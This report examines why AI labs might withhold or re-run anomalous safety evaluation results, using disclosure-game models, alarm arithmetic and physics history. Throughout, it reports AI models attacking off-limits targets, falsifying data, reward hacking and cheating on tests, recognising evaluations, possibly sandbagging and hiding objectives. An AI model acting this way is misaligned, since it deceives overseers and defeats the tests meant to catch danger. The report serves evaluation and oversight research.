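# Pressures to withhold or re-run anomalous AI safety evaluation results

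## How AI safety evaluations work and what counts as an anomalous result

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI model to help people judge the harm it could do. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called labs, run these tests during development and before release, and invite outside organisations to run more. The results help a lab decide whether to release a model, with what safeguards, and how tightly to guard it in the meantime. Most results are roughly what people expected. When one isn't, someone has to choose whether to believe it, run the test again, explain it away or publish it, and that person often has a release date to meet or a working relationship to protect.

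AI safety evaluations are mainly of two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a field where skill could cause serious harm, such as biology, hacking or automated AI research. An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, for example whether it deceives people or breaks restrictions. Testers want to see the model's best performance in a capability test and its usual behavior in an alignment test, so they may need to interpret the same score quite differently.

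The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an alignment evaluation prompted by a real accident. Earlier in 2026, AI agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then took the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string (a "flag"), and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. The goal was to test whether a model that kept failing at the assigned problem would attack the easier, forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI warns against relying on the zero rate because the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

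### From test design to public document

Astra's hacking ability is the capability example, and OpenAI published enough about it to trace one result almost completely. The test was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed code, the patch that fixed it, a short description and ordinary debugging tools, but no example of a successful attack.

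The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. The model works inside a "harness", software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. The harness and the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) can both change a score substantially. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) cites a British government hacking test in which a tenfold larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%, and results were still improving at the largest budget tested. A low score can therefore result from too little effort by the testers.

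In ExploitBench the model gets five attempts at each flaw, and a grader checks for 16 steps on the way to a full break-in. The score for flaw *i* is

- *s*ᵢ = 1 if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution (the attacker can run whatever code they like), and otherwise
- *s*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ/16, where *k*ᵢ is the number of different steps the model demonstrated across the five attempts.

The final score is the average of *s*ᵢ over all 41 flaws. Pooling five attempts makes sense for measuring what a model can do at all, but it would be a poor measure of how reliably the model does it.

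Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, which looked too good. The flaws were old and public, so they might have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in through a different published one that it recalled. So OpenAI's staff built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two flaws nobody had reported before. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI handled the suspicious result well, because it explained why it doubted the first test, built a better one and published both.

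OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in one of its models, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed that level on September 1 and released the model two days later with a system card, a document that summarises a model's tests and safeguards. Neither post names the people who weighed the evidence.

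### Thresholds and their price

"Critical" is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a lab has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Under OpenAI's rules, a model meets this threshold in hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. No benchmark score translates directly into either condition, so someone has to argue from the scores that a model does or does not meet the definition.

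A numerical threshold still leaves room for judgment, because the scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses it. One of OpenAI's biology tests has an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but it refused many of the questions, and its score rises to 90% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation.

Crossing a threshold costs time and money. After its August finding OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and added encryption, isolated test environments and constant monitoring. Axios, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), reported that the company was delaying the release. At launch, only a small group of testers was to get the most advanced hacking abilities. (OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but that followed the Hugging Face incident.)

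Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses a different kind of threshold for automated AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic plans much heavier security and logging of its own development work once the threshold is crossed. It also says it cannot commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry, so the consequences of crossing the threshold depend partly on what competitors do.

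### Who does the testing, and where the results appear

Lab teams have the deepest access and do most of the evaluation work. Outside testers are also called third-party evaluators. One of them, METR, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free tokens from them. Apollo Research tests for deception and sabotage. SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biology, and private firms such as Irregular test models' hacking abilities. Governments have their own institutes, and the one that appears most in this report is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

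Outside evaluators usually have less access and less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that they often get "black-box" access, meaning they can send questions to a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. They also tend to get days with the model rather than weeks. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. Many work under agreements that let the lab review what they publish.

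Labs report most results in two kinds of document. A system card is released with a particular model. A risk report gives a lab's argument about how much risk its models pose, considering both tests and safeguards. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Its experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate, usually before the board sees it. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and promises to disclose the existence of each redaction.

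In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account. Outside review can only help to a limited extent when the evidence is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

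### What makes a result anomalous

An anomalous result is one far above or below what earlier models, other evaluators or the lab's own forecast led people to expect. It need not cross a threshold, and a result that crosses one when expected is not anomalous. For example, METR's test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not produce an anomalous result, because the improvement it found was in line with the trend and with METR's other evidence.

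*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the two Astra models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. The institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Geo News reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

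An anomalous result has four possible explanations: chance, a fault in the test, a change in how the model behaves when tested, or a real finding.

Evaluation results depend partly on chance because a model can act differently each time it runs, and a rare behaviour may appear only over many runs. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would probably have seen no falsification, since the chance of that at a true rate of 0.17% is 0.9983¹⁰⁰, or about 84%. The difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance, but a report of zero cases in 100 runs would have left out a behaviour that does occur.

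Faults in a test can raise or lower a model's score. Contamination raises it, as does reward hacking, where a model gets credit through a shortcut. Refusals and broken problems lower it. OpenAI gives its model GPT-5.4 as an example of reward hacking. METR first estimated that model's "time horizon" at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 once human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking. The measure, from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On a protein-binding test, OpenAI noticed that some interim versions of Astra had used a variable name containing "single_true" to work out how many correct answers to expect. The released model scored 0% on that test, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaked hint doesn't explain the zero, since it would tend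 to raise a score. OpenAI was already replacing the test and has now retired it.

A model may also behave differently because it notices signs that it is being tested. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and its limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

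The remaining possibility is that the result is real. The best support is agreement between tests that don't share weaknesses. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular used its own challenges on real software and hardware. Success on the hard ones rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, though neither model solved any in the top tier. Together with OpenAI's own tests and the Zero Energy runs, these results make it hard to attribute the jump in hacking ability to contamination in one benchmark.

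More than one explanation can apply to the same result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error in the institute's Zero Energy test gave the model a head start. Most of the finding was very probably still real, but anyone who wanted to dismiss the result could point to the error.

Reassuring results can also be anomalous, and they deserve the same suspicion. The fall from 55.4% to zero on the planted flags is as large a departure from the previous model as anything in the hacking results. AISI's own alignment test of Astra was less reassuring. In simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI does not yet know how much Astra's suspicion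 that the setting was fake affected these results. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that much less bad behaviour in later models could be a reason for more worry, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Where a result can disappear

A result can drop out at several points between the design of a test and the public document, and each has innocent versions.

A test may never be run. Evaluators who have only three days with a model must leave out many tests, and labs also retire tests, often for good reason. OpenAI dropped two older hacking tests because recent models had come close to the maximum score. Testers may also run a test again. Charnock and colleagues count this among the benefits of longer access, since evaluators can debug their tests and avoid false alarms. Rerunning a test becomes a problem when only the later result is kept.

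Reinterpretation is harder to judge from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as success. The error ranges were 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. METR published all three estimates, called none of them robust, and relied partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Using the trend is sensible when a measurement is this noisy, but it could also lead evaluators to discount a true outlier, because an outlier would depart from the trend.

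A lab can report a result so vaguely that nobody outside can use it. In its August notice, OpenAI reported "significant advancements" in hacking but gave no scores, although these followed within a month. A result may also go unpublished. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it, but added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

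## What a lab gains and loses by disclosing an unexpected result

A lab that gets an unexpected result usually knows far more about it than anyone outside, and its managers can often decide how much to disclose. They have incentives both to publish the result and to withhold it. Most of the evidence for these incentives is indirect. For example, a delay costs a lab money, but that alone doesn't show that any lab has hidden a result to avoid one.

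### Reasons to keep quiet

An anomalous result takes time to investigate, and it often arrives shortly before a planned release. Delaying the release can put a lab behind its rivals, which is expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz called this poor growth by the company's standards and blamed it partly on a period when its models compared badly with its rivals'. Quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion is about $180 million a day, so losing even a few percent of customers during a delay would be costly.

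Competition also gives conscientious people a reason to carry on. If one lab stops to investigate, a less careful competitor may take its customers, and the world may be no safer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's plans as accepting outside evaluators who work inside the company, but slowing development only if the whole industry does. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that an employee named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and then left. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

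Crossing a threshold can also disrupt a lab's work, as OpenAI's pause in internal work on Astra showed. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required the company to put safeguards in place at each level of capability. Anthropic has since loosened those commitments. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. The change probably also weakens the motive to hide results. If a score would force a company to stop selling its best product, its staff have a strong reason to find fault with the test. But under a looser rule, the company may do very little in response to an alarming score.

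Disclosing and withholding a result both carry legal risk. A published result is a record of what the company knew, and people harmed later could use it in court. Insurance may not cover the damages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Withholding a result becomes risky once a company sells shares to the public, because investors can sue over misleading statements in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers.

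Anthropic now faces that risk. It filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and went public on November 19, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bad news can lower the share price, which may discourage disclosure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the people it affects alongside profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock less for that reason. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures about serious safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. The same investors may therefore want to hear about bad results but dislike what the company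 does in response.

Ordinary shareholders have little formal power over the decision to disclose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder for a company to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

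The personal incentives are the hardest to document. A researcher who reports an alarming result may hold up colleagues' work for weeks, and if the cause turns out to be a broken test, people will remember the false alarm. If the researcher stays quiet about a real result, probably nobody will trace the omission back to them. Being wrong alone is also more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else. Economists call staying close to others' answers for this reason reputational herding. A company can suffer similarly if it is the only one to publish. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had contacted the authorities about its users in some tests, news coverage largely presented this as a problem with Claude, although few other companies were publishing comparable tests.

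### Reasons to publish

A lab that publishes unwelcome results makes its reassuring results easier to believe. This matters most to a company like Anthropic, whose brand depends on safety, but any lab that wants large businesses or governments as customers needs them to trust its documents. A reputation for safety also helps with hiring, as it did with Coxon.

Researchers want credit for what they find, and a strange result makes a better paper than a routine one. They therefore have much more reason to publish an anomaly than the routine results that would put it in context, such as nine earlier tests in which nothing happened.

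A lab may also be unable to keep a result quiet for long. Once a model is on sale, thousands of outsiders can test it, and a lab that knew about a dangerous ability looks much worse if somebody else announces it first. This pressure to disclose is weaker for rare misbehaviour, which outsiders may never see, and it hardly applies to models that a company uses only internally.

Some alarming results are good publicity. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations under a programme called Glasswing. In a newsletter that month, Nolan (2026) wrote that this put Anthropic in an enviable commercial position, ahead on capability and closer to the business and security customers it wanted. Anthropic was to cover the first $100 million of participants' costs, and early estimates suggested that it could then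 charge them about five times what it charged for its previous model, Opus.

Published results can also win support for regulation. A lab that thinks the whole industry should slow down, but won't do so alone, needs evidence that persuades governments to make its competitors slow down too. Labs' statements about their own testing have influenced law before. GovAI notes that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on those frameworks.

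### The charge that labs exaggerate

Critics argue that labs overstate how dangerous their models are because talk of danger is good for business. A model that is too dangerous to release must be very capable, so the warning also advertises the model, and outsiders without access can't check it. Restricting access makes the product scarce, which supports a high price. Strict rules are also easier for a rich company to follow than for a new one. The State of AI makes the commercial part of this case against Anthropic, arguing that for five years, talking about existential risk had almost no downside for the company and set it apart from other labs.

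The critics have some good evidence. The restricted release of Mythos fits their account closely, since Anthropic warned about the model and stood to earn more from it. Labs also write most of their own test scenarios and choose which findings to put in the headline. Some of the most alarming claims don't come from tests at all. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a range that no score in a system card implies.

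A warning can be true even if the lab profits from it. When OpenAI announced that its models had become much better at hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar jump on its own test network. The institute has no model to sell, and its test would have exposed an exaggeration.

Nolan reports that Anthropic kept its warnings about danger in its prospectus, even though the document could get it sued. This suggests that the warnings were not only marketing. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Mowshowitz, however, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary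 technical problem, and he accused the company of playing the danger down to look like a normal business.

Neither reading settles the matter, because a prospectus is a poor guide to what managers believe. Companies list every risk they can think of, since investors can sue over an omitted risk but rarely over a disclosed one. Risk factors take up nearly a third of the 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, who studies stock market launches at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. The prospectus is still evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic talks about danger only when it has nothing to lose by doing so.

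A better test is which results labs publish. A lab that wanted only to seem powerful would publicise hacking scores and leave out tests in which its model faked data or attacked a forbidden target. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes both kinds of result. But most of the worst misbehaviour it reports is by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra looks much improved by comparison. That is consistent with honest reporting, but also with a company that finds it easier to publish bad results once it has better ones to show alongside them.

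The charge that labs exaggerate is generally strong against broad forecasts of catastrophe and weak against measured results that outsiders have reproduced. A lab could also exaggerate and conceal at the same time, by overstating how powerful its model is, which impresses customers, and understating how often the model disobeys, which worries them.

### Why silence doesn't always give a lab away

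Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice since the early 1980s, in which a seller knows how good a product is and buyers don't. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but can't lie. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that under these conditions the seller ends up revealing everything, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose that safety results range from 0 (very alarming) to 1 (very reassuring), with every value equally likely, and that each lab wants outsiders to think its result is as high as possible. If every lab is silent, outsiders assume the average, 0.5, so any lab with a result above 0.5 gains by publishing it. The labs still silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and the average falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every lab with a result above 0 has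 published. If it worked for AI labs, disclosure rules would be unnecessary, because competition for trust would lead labs to reveal every result.

The argument assumes that outsiders know the lab has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report, and a manager with nothing to report can't prove it.

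Applied to AI, let *q* be the probability that a lab has a result at all. It might have none because it never ran the test or because the test broke. Suppose that labs withhold every result below some cut-off *t*. The silent labs are then a mixture:

- labs with no result, with weight 1 − *q*, which outsiders value at the overall average of 1/2
- labs hiding a result, with weight *qt*, whose results average *t*/2.

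The best estimate outsiders can make about a silent lab is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*·*t*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q*·*t*]

A lab whose result is exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

*q*·*t*²/2 + (1 − *q*)·*t* − (1 − *q*)/2 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

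If outsiders think there is an even chance that the lab has a result (*q* = 0.5), *t* is 0.41, so labs withhold the worst 41% of results. At *q* = 0.9, they withhold the worst 24%. Labs disclose everything only at *q* = 1, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

The outsiders in this model know that some silent labs are hiding something, but they can't tell which, so they mark all of them down. At *q* = 0.5 they value every silent lab at 0.41, while the hidden results average only 0.21. Other labs' concealment therefore hurts labs that really have nothing to report, which get 0.41 instead of the 0.5 they deserve. At *q* = 0.9 about two thirds of the silent labs are hiding a result.

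Unravelling also assumes that publishing does a lab no harm. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small cost of disclosure lets sellers withhold bad news. Suppose that publishing any result lowers a lab's payoff by 0.1 on the same scale, and everyone knows that the result exists. The lab then publishes only when its result minus 0.1 is above *t*/2, the average of the results that stay hidden. That gives *t* = 0.2, so the worst 20% stay hidden. Delays, legal risk and bad press all lower the payoff in this way, although in practice they are worse for alarming results than for reassuring ones. Combining the two models gives the following shares.

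| Probability that the lab has a result | Withheld if publishing is free | Withheld if publishing costs 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | worst 41% | worst 52% |
| 0.9 | worst 24% | worst 35% |
| 1 | none | worst 20% |

The table suggests that more results would be published if publishing were less burdensome or if it were harder to pretend that there is no result. Later theory supports the second approach. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled a market where some investors can find out whether a company has received information. He showed that the cut-off below which companies withhold information falls steadily as investors become more likely to find out. In *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, Rappoport (2025) proved more generally that people who expect more evidence to exist draw a less favourable conclusion from whatever they see.

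For AI labs, publishing which tests they ran therefore matters as much as publishing the scores. A list of tests raises *q* to nearly 1 for each test on it. If a lab says that it ran a sabotage test but reports no score, readers can suspect that the result was bad, which they couldn't do if they had never heard of the test. The list has to be written before the results exist, or at least kept outside the control of anyone who might want to edit it, since a lab could otherwise remove the tests with awkward results.

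The disclosure models fit AI imperfectly in one respect, because they assume that everyone agrees on which results are good. A high hacking score alarms a regulator but may attract a customer, so the results a lab is most likely to withhold depend on whom it wants to impress. A lab that mainly wants to look powerful might hide a disappointing capability score. A list of tests would help expose that omission too.

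### How people read silence in experiments

Even with a complete list, disclosure works only if readers are suspicious enough of the gaps, and experiments suggest that many aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender knew something that a receiver wanted to learn, and could either disclose it or say nothing. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers judged silence too generously, and senders withheld bad news because they expected this. On average, the senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately.

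Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. That is discouraging for AI, because people who read system cards rarely find out what a lab left out and so have little chance to learn. Field studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades have also found businesses concealing more than the theory predicts. A VoxEU column argues that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a business discloses nothing.

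A lab with dozens of results usually chooses some to feature rather than staying completely silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of choice. A sender saw a hidden value and one or more noisy signals about it, then chose which signals to show a receiver, up to a limit of either one or three. The receiver tried to guess the value, and the sender earned more the higher the guess. The number of signals available was either equal to the limit, or 10, or 50, and both players knew this number.

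When senders could show everything they had, they often hid the bad signals, as in earlier experiments. When they had 10 or 50 signals to choose from, they hardly needed to hide any, because they could fill every slot with good ones. Receivers became more suspicious as the pool grew, but their guesses were still too high in every version of the game. Their errors were about the same size whether the sender had hidden evidence or picked it selectively, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

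A minority of senders, however, showed their best signals only when the hidden value was high, apparently because they disliked misleading people. This made communication more honest than theory predicts, and it suggests that the honesty of a lab's reports depends partly on the character of the people who write them.

The experiment also shows that a rule forcing senders to fill every slot does almost nothing when they have many signals to choose from, because they would fill the slots anyway. A law requiring labs to report "some safety results" in each system card would have the same weakness. The players knew how many signals existed, but readers of a system card usually don't know how many tests a lab ran. A list of tests would give readers about as much information as the players had. That should make them more sceptical of a handful of good scores, but still not sceptical enough, judging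 by the experiment.

Secret testing can hurt the lab as well. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) modelled a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, can run more in private, and discloses only the outcomes it likes. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender could run, and the sender could gain by picking among them, the sender does worse than it would if the audience trusted it to run only the announced one. An honest lab is therefore better off if it can prove that it has no undisclosed results, which gives it a selfish reason to let outsiders check.

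## Re-running a test until the result looks normal

Instead of withholding an alarming result, a lab can re-run the test and replace it with a more reassuring one. Testers have little reason to recheck a score that is about what everyone expected, but when a score is surprising, they look for bugs, adjust the settings and repeat the test. This asymmetric checking will leave the published results too close to what people expected, even if nobody is dishonest and each check is justified.

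### Good reasons to run a test again

Most surprising results are mistakes. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn joked that it was a law of physics that no experiment gives quite the expected number. Bokulich and Bocchi explain in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that he also thought the overwhelming majority of these discrepancies disappear when scientists look more closely.

AI tests can go wrong in many ways. METR (2026), for example, found that the fitting procedure for its own time horizon estimates included an extra penalty term that distorted the curves. Removing the term in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

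Models also cheat. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions on one task to learn about a hidden set of tests, and on another extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Success by cheating is weak evidence that the model can do the task.

Poor elicitation is a third reason. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. Among the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was switched on. Small shortfalls in the setup can multiply. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's ability, and their effects are independent, only 39% is left. The audited papers aren't labs' safety evaluations, but a lab that tests a model with a weak setup will underestimate its ability in the same way.

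Cheating raises a capability score and poor elicitation lowers it, so a team that re-checks only alarmingly high scores will find the cheating and miss the poor elicitation. The remaining errors will tend to understate the model's capabilities, even if every correction the team made was right.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that a lab thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is past a threshold. Its test raises an alarm for 80% of models that are past the threshold and for 10% of models that aren't. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be past the threshold and 40 of those would set off the alarm. Of the other 950, 95 would set it off too. So the chance that an alarm is real is

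0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

The alarm has raised the chance of danger from 5% to about 30%, while a reassuring result would have lowered it to 1.2%. A manager who says "it's probably a bug" is therefore right about 70% of the time, but a 30% chance of danger is far too high to ignore if the threshold marks a serious risk.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the previous model came close to the threshold, the lab might start at 20%, and the same alarm would then be real two times out of three. Dismissing alarms as bugs gets less reasonable as models approach a threshold, even if it worked well for years.

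### Keeping the first reassuring run

It is sensible to investigate a 30% chance, often by running the test again, but a lab can misuse the extra runs. Suppose it repeats an alarming test up to three times, stops at the first reassuring result and reports only that one. It then catches a dangerous model only if all four runs are alarming. If each run independently has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The lab would miss 59% of dangerous models, compared with 20% if it accepted the first result.

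This practice removes nearly all the false alarms, so it can easily feel like good science. A safe model sets off four alarms in a row only once in 10,000 tries. The team is usually right to dismiss the alarms that go away when it re-runs the test, but about one in six of them is real.

The discarded runs contain most of the information. The lab would report that a model passed whether it did so on the first run or only after one, two or three alarms. A model that passes the first time has a 1.2% chance of being past the threshold. If it passes after one alarm, the chance is 8.6%, which is higher than before any testing. If it passes after two alarms the chance is 43%, and after three it is 86%.

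Repeating a test is useful if the lab counts every run. If it ran the test four times on every model and treated two or more alarms as a warning, it would miss 2.7% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5.2% of safe ones. Both error rates are lower than with a single run. This requires a log of every run, including those that somebody later decides to discard.

Runs of the same test are rarely independent, however, because they share the same prompts, bugs and blind spots. If every run repeats the first one's answer, re-running changes nothing, and the lab still misses 20% of dangerous models. For cases between full independence and exact repetition, one can use a model that METR tried on its time-horizon data. It assumes that repeated attempts at a task share one probability of success, which varies from task to task around the predicted value. The model gives the following results when the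 lab keeps the first reassuring run.

| Correlation between runs | Dangerous models missed | Safe models still flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 59% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 3% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 10% |

METR assumed a correlation of 0.1 in its modelling rather than measuring it, and the right value for a safety test could be quite different.

Correlation between runs makes the practice less harmful but also less useful, because a broken test environment may produce the same false alarm every time, and the team then has to find and fix the fault. Changing the prompt, the grader or the token budget makes the runs less alike, so the share of dangerous models the lab misses rises again. It can exceed 59% if the changes also weaken elicitation. For example, if the chance of detection falls from 80% to 70%, 60% and 50% over the four runs, and the runs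 are otherwise independent, the lab misses 83% of dangerous models.

### How physicists drifted towards the expected answer

Physicists have long worried about this problem, and their past measurements are easier to judge because we now know the right answers. The best-known story comes from Richard Feynman's book *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*. In the 1910s Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using charged oil drops, and got a slightly low value because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later results rose towards the right value in small steps, because physicists looked harder for errors when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

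The published values only partly support this. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists Millikan's value as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, while the modern value is 1.602. X-ray measurements gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and, by 1931, 1.603, which is slightly above the modern value, so the correction was fairly quick. Only two of the measurements made by newer methods look tied to Millikan's, and the error range of one of those includes the modern value.

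Millikan also left some of his own drops out of his calculations, and a 1982 book accused him of misconduct for it. According to the Linda Hall Library, historians have largely cleared him, because those measurements were uncertain and including them still gives nearly the right charge. They could work this out only because a record of the discarded drops survived.

The speed of light is a better example. In 1929 Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley who compiled the best values of physical constants, recommended 299,796 km/s, with a probable error of 4 km/s. By 1941 he had eight results from six investigators using four different methods. The results agreed well, so he lowered the value to 299,776, with the same probable error. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his first figure was nearly right and his second was wrong by about four times its stated error. Some physicists had taken the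 falling measurements as evidence that the speed of light was changing.

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff argued that this was a bandwagon effect, as Bokulich and Bocchi recount. Birge had already heard from his colleague Ernest Lawrence that a precise experiment has many faults at first, which tend to give results far from the accepted value. The experimenter fixes them one by one until the result comes close to that value, and "then he stops!" Any remaining faults stay in the published result.

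The agreement between four different methods was weaker evidence than it looked, because the experimenters knew what number to expect. That knowledge could have biased all four results, even though the methods themselves shouldn't all have the same faults. Outside AI evaluators have the same problem if they learn the lab's score before finishing their own test. They may investigate a large disagreement but accept a close match without much thought.

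Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, looked for the same pattern in measurements of four particle properties. They compared each result with the average published before it and with the value physicists later accepted. For each comparison they calculated chi-squared, which divides each distance by its stated error, squares the results and adds them up. It should have been about 83 if the errors were accurate, but it was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the later values. The measurements were therefore closer to what physicists already believed than to the values they later accepted. Klein and Roodman are cautious about the cause, because experiments that share a technique can also share an unnoticed flaw.

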